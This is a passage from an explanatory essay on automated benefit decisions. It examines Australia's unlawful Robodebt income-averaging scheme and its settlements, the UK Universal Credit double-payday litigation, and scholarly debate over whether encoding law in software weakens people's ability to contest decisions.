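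In pilots the year before, only about 40 per cent of recipients had made contact. Some who responded online confirmed their annual total, which was correct, but were not warned that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 of the people the online system had dealt with, or 76 per cent, had debts based on averaging.

The software also had ordinary programming errors. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it could count earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Correcting these errors would not have removed the student's debt, because the designers intended the software to average her income.

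In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported on the scheme's business rules, the instructions behind the software. He concluded that they accurately captured the legislative and policy requirements. The Department of Social Services had at first given him only new legal advice in favour of averaging, which cited no statute or case. When he asked for earlier advice, it supplied the 2014 documents with an untrue explanation of why they no longer applied. Ministers and officials then used his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

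### Appeals that corrected one debt at a time

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal if they could work out what had happened. Some tribunal members set debts aside because an average alone is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The Department of Human Services corrected those debts but kept averaging other people's income. If it disagreed with the decisions, it should have referred them to the Department of Social Services, which could have considered an appeal. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

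In 2018 a tribunal decision relied on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member. The decision led the Department of Social Services to consult a law firm, whose draft advice in August said that averaging was not permissible. Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it. When a recipient named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the Department of Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court ruled on averaging.

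The government finally conceded in the case of Deanna Amato. According to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, the government had claimed A$2,754 from her, sent letters to her old address, added a penalty when she didn't reply, and seized her tax refund. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court made orders, with the government's consent, that the debt was unlawful. The Canberra Times' *irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* quotes the judge as saying there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight. Eight days earlier, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts solely on this assumption.

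### Refunds and settlements

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It promised to refund the money and withdraw the debts, and it paid a further A$112 million to settle a class action. The court declared that a debt was invalid if it was based solely on averaged tax data, without other evidence that the person had probably earned a constant amount each fortnight.

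The judge in 2021 thought ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

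The documents supported a new claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it. The claim never went to trial. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court of Australia approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

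About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Most of those eligible can choose either a fixed payment (A$1,000 or A$1,750) or an individual assessment of their losses. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments based on individual assessments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion, but that figure appears to include the withdrawn debts, which the government had no right to collect.

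### Two paydays in one month

Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, uses monthly assessment periods that begin on the same day each month for a given claimant. Software calculates the award from the wages employers report for that period. Unlike Robodebt, it uses actual payments and dates, but it went wrong when a weekend or bank holiday moved a payday.

Suppose a mother earns £1,000 a month, payable on the 30th, and her assessment periods also begin on the 30th. In 2020, 30 May was a Saturday, so her employer paid her on Friday 29 May. The period from 30 April to 29 May then included two payments, and the next period included none.

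Parents and some other claimants have a work allowance, an amount they can earn each month before their benefit falls. At the time, each pound above the allowance reduced the benefit by 63 pence. With an allowance of £300 and a full award of £1,200, the moved payday has this effect:

| | First period | Second period | Total benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One payment in each period | £759 | £759 | £1,518 |
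| Both payments in the first period | £129 | £1,200 | £1,329 |

She loses £189 because the second month's allowance goes unused, though her total earnings over the two months are the same. She also has to budget for an award that varies from £129 to £1,200.

Danielle Johnson and three other working mothers challenged the department's practice of counting all wages received within fixed dates. The department argued that this practice allowed software to calculate awards without an official deciding which month each payment belonged to. It said that exceptions would make an automated system more complicated and expensive, and that any fixed period would produce some awkward cases.

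In 2019 the High Court ruled that the department had misread regulation 54, which governs the calculation. *Unlawful and nonsensical*, by Garden Court North Chambers, reports the court's view that earned income had to be based on the wages received in a period but need not equal them. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), but the mothers still won because it was irrational not to provide another way to calculate their income (Hall, *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages*). In English law, a decision is irrational if no reasonable authority could have made it.

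On the High Court's reading, the software misapplied a lawful regulation, and a programmer could have corrected the error. On the Court of Appeal's reading, however, the software followed the regulations correctly, and the fault was that the regulations made no exception for these claimants, so checking the code against them would have found nothing wrong.

Lady Justice Rose described an exception that would have solved the problem. If payday falls on a day when banks are closed and the claimant receives two roughly equal payments in one period, the second probably belongs to the next period. According to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, she noted that the department had already refined the system many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". Software can easily check the calendar, but someone has to decide how similar two payments must be to count as roughly equal,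 for instance when one includes overtime.

The government amended the regulations in November 2020. In an answer reproduced in StreetGuide's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2020), a minister told Parliament that monthly earnings in such cases would in future be moved to another assessment period.

The Johnson ruling did not automatically help everyone with the same problem. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, the department had set a claimant's award at zero four times in 2020 because two months' salary fell into one period. In August 2021, more than a year after the ruling, a lower tribunal upheld all four decisions, holding that the ruling could not help this claimant. The Upper Tribunal set the four decisions aside as unlawful.

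### Who interprets the law, and when people can object

Legal scholars object that built-in rules make official decisions harder to contest. Danielle Citron argued in 2008 that programmers who translate policy into code inevitably alter it, and so make new rules without the public scrutiny that rule-making normally requires. One of her examples was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules.

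Mireille Hildebrandt, who is concerned about the separation of powers, writes that code-driven law serves to "fold enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke" (quoted in Sileno, 2024, *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*). Laurence Diver adds that written law takes effect only after someone has read it and decided to act, which gives people time to object. Code can act immediately, without that delay. Crafa likewise argues that people can challenge a wrong tax rate in court, but that a program which enforces its own rules leaves no room to disagree about what they mean.

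Robodebt supports Citron's argument about interpretive power, although officials, not programmers, were the main people using it. They chose an interpretation that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had questioned, and the software applied it to hundreds of thousands of people before a court ruled on it. An officer who knew the student had started work in January could have dropped the case, but the Royal Commission found that the automated rules had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

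Diver's argument about delay fits Robodebt less well, because people had time to respond before the system raised a debt. Amato couldn't use that time because the letters went to an old address. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that others received letters that didn't explain the basis of the debt, so they couldn't tell whether it was wrong. An agency has to give people reasons as well as time if it wants them to be able to object.

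### Whether better design would have helped

One reply to these scholars is that published code is easier to inspect than thousands of decisions by officials. Anyone can test published code on an invented case, as programmers do with Catala, the language for statutes. Running Robodebt's rules on the student's income would have exposed the problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended making business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

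But the Ombudsman examined Robodebt's rules and approved them. The Australian Council of Social Service had told the responsible minister in December 2016 why averaging was flawed, almost three years before the government stopped using it. Published code would have given critics better evidence but not the authority to stop the scheme, and the departments that had this authority already knew of the problem.

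Sileno replies that designers should assume any encoding may be wrong, and build in ways for people to appeal and for courts to overrule it. In Robodebt, for example, a tribunal decision against averaging could have automatically suspended every similar debt until the department appealed or changed its method. Allens Hub (2023), a research centre on technology and law, told the Royal Commission that software can support appeals and traceable reasons, and that Robodebt had no functional appeals process.

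An override also needs a legal basis. As the Court of Appeal read regulation 54, the regulations gave officials no power to move a mother's wages into the next month, even if the software had offered the option.

An encoding can also help people challenge a decision. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) had a language model encode California's rules on food assistance. For 50 cases from the state's appeal hearings, a solver then checked whether officials' reasons for their decisions were consistent with those rules and the facts of the case. When the solver finds a contradiction, it identifies the provisions involved, which an applicant could cite in an appeal. A contradiction shows that the explanation is inadequate, but the applicant may still have been ineligible. The check also depends on who wrote the encoding. If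 Robodebt's designers had written it and treated averaged income as actual income, the student's debt would have passed the check.

Defenders of automation can also point out that people caused most of the harm in both cases. Apart from Robodebt's programming errors, the software did what officials had specified. In Australia, ministers and officials adopted a policy that contradicted the statute, and officials then misled the Ombudsman and disregarded the tribunal. In the UK, the fault was in the regulations, and a tribunal later failed to apply the Johnson ruling.

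Automation greatly increased the number of people affected. The original plan for Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments. At their previous rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed more than 40 years to work through them, and far fewer people would have received debts by the time of the tribunal's early decisions against income averaging.

iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the Australian government accepted the commission's recommendation to consider a legal framework for automated decisions. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney judges that recent reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. The commission addressed one of these causes directly in its recommendations on appeals. It recommended publishing first-level tribunal decisions that reach significant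 legal conclusions, and creating a system to bring significant decisions to the attention of the head of the Department of Social Services. Under such a system, the first ruling against averaging would have reached someone with the authority to question every debt calculated that way.
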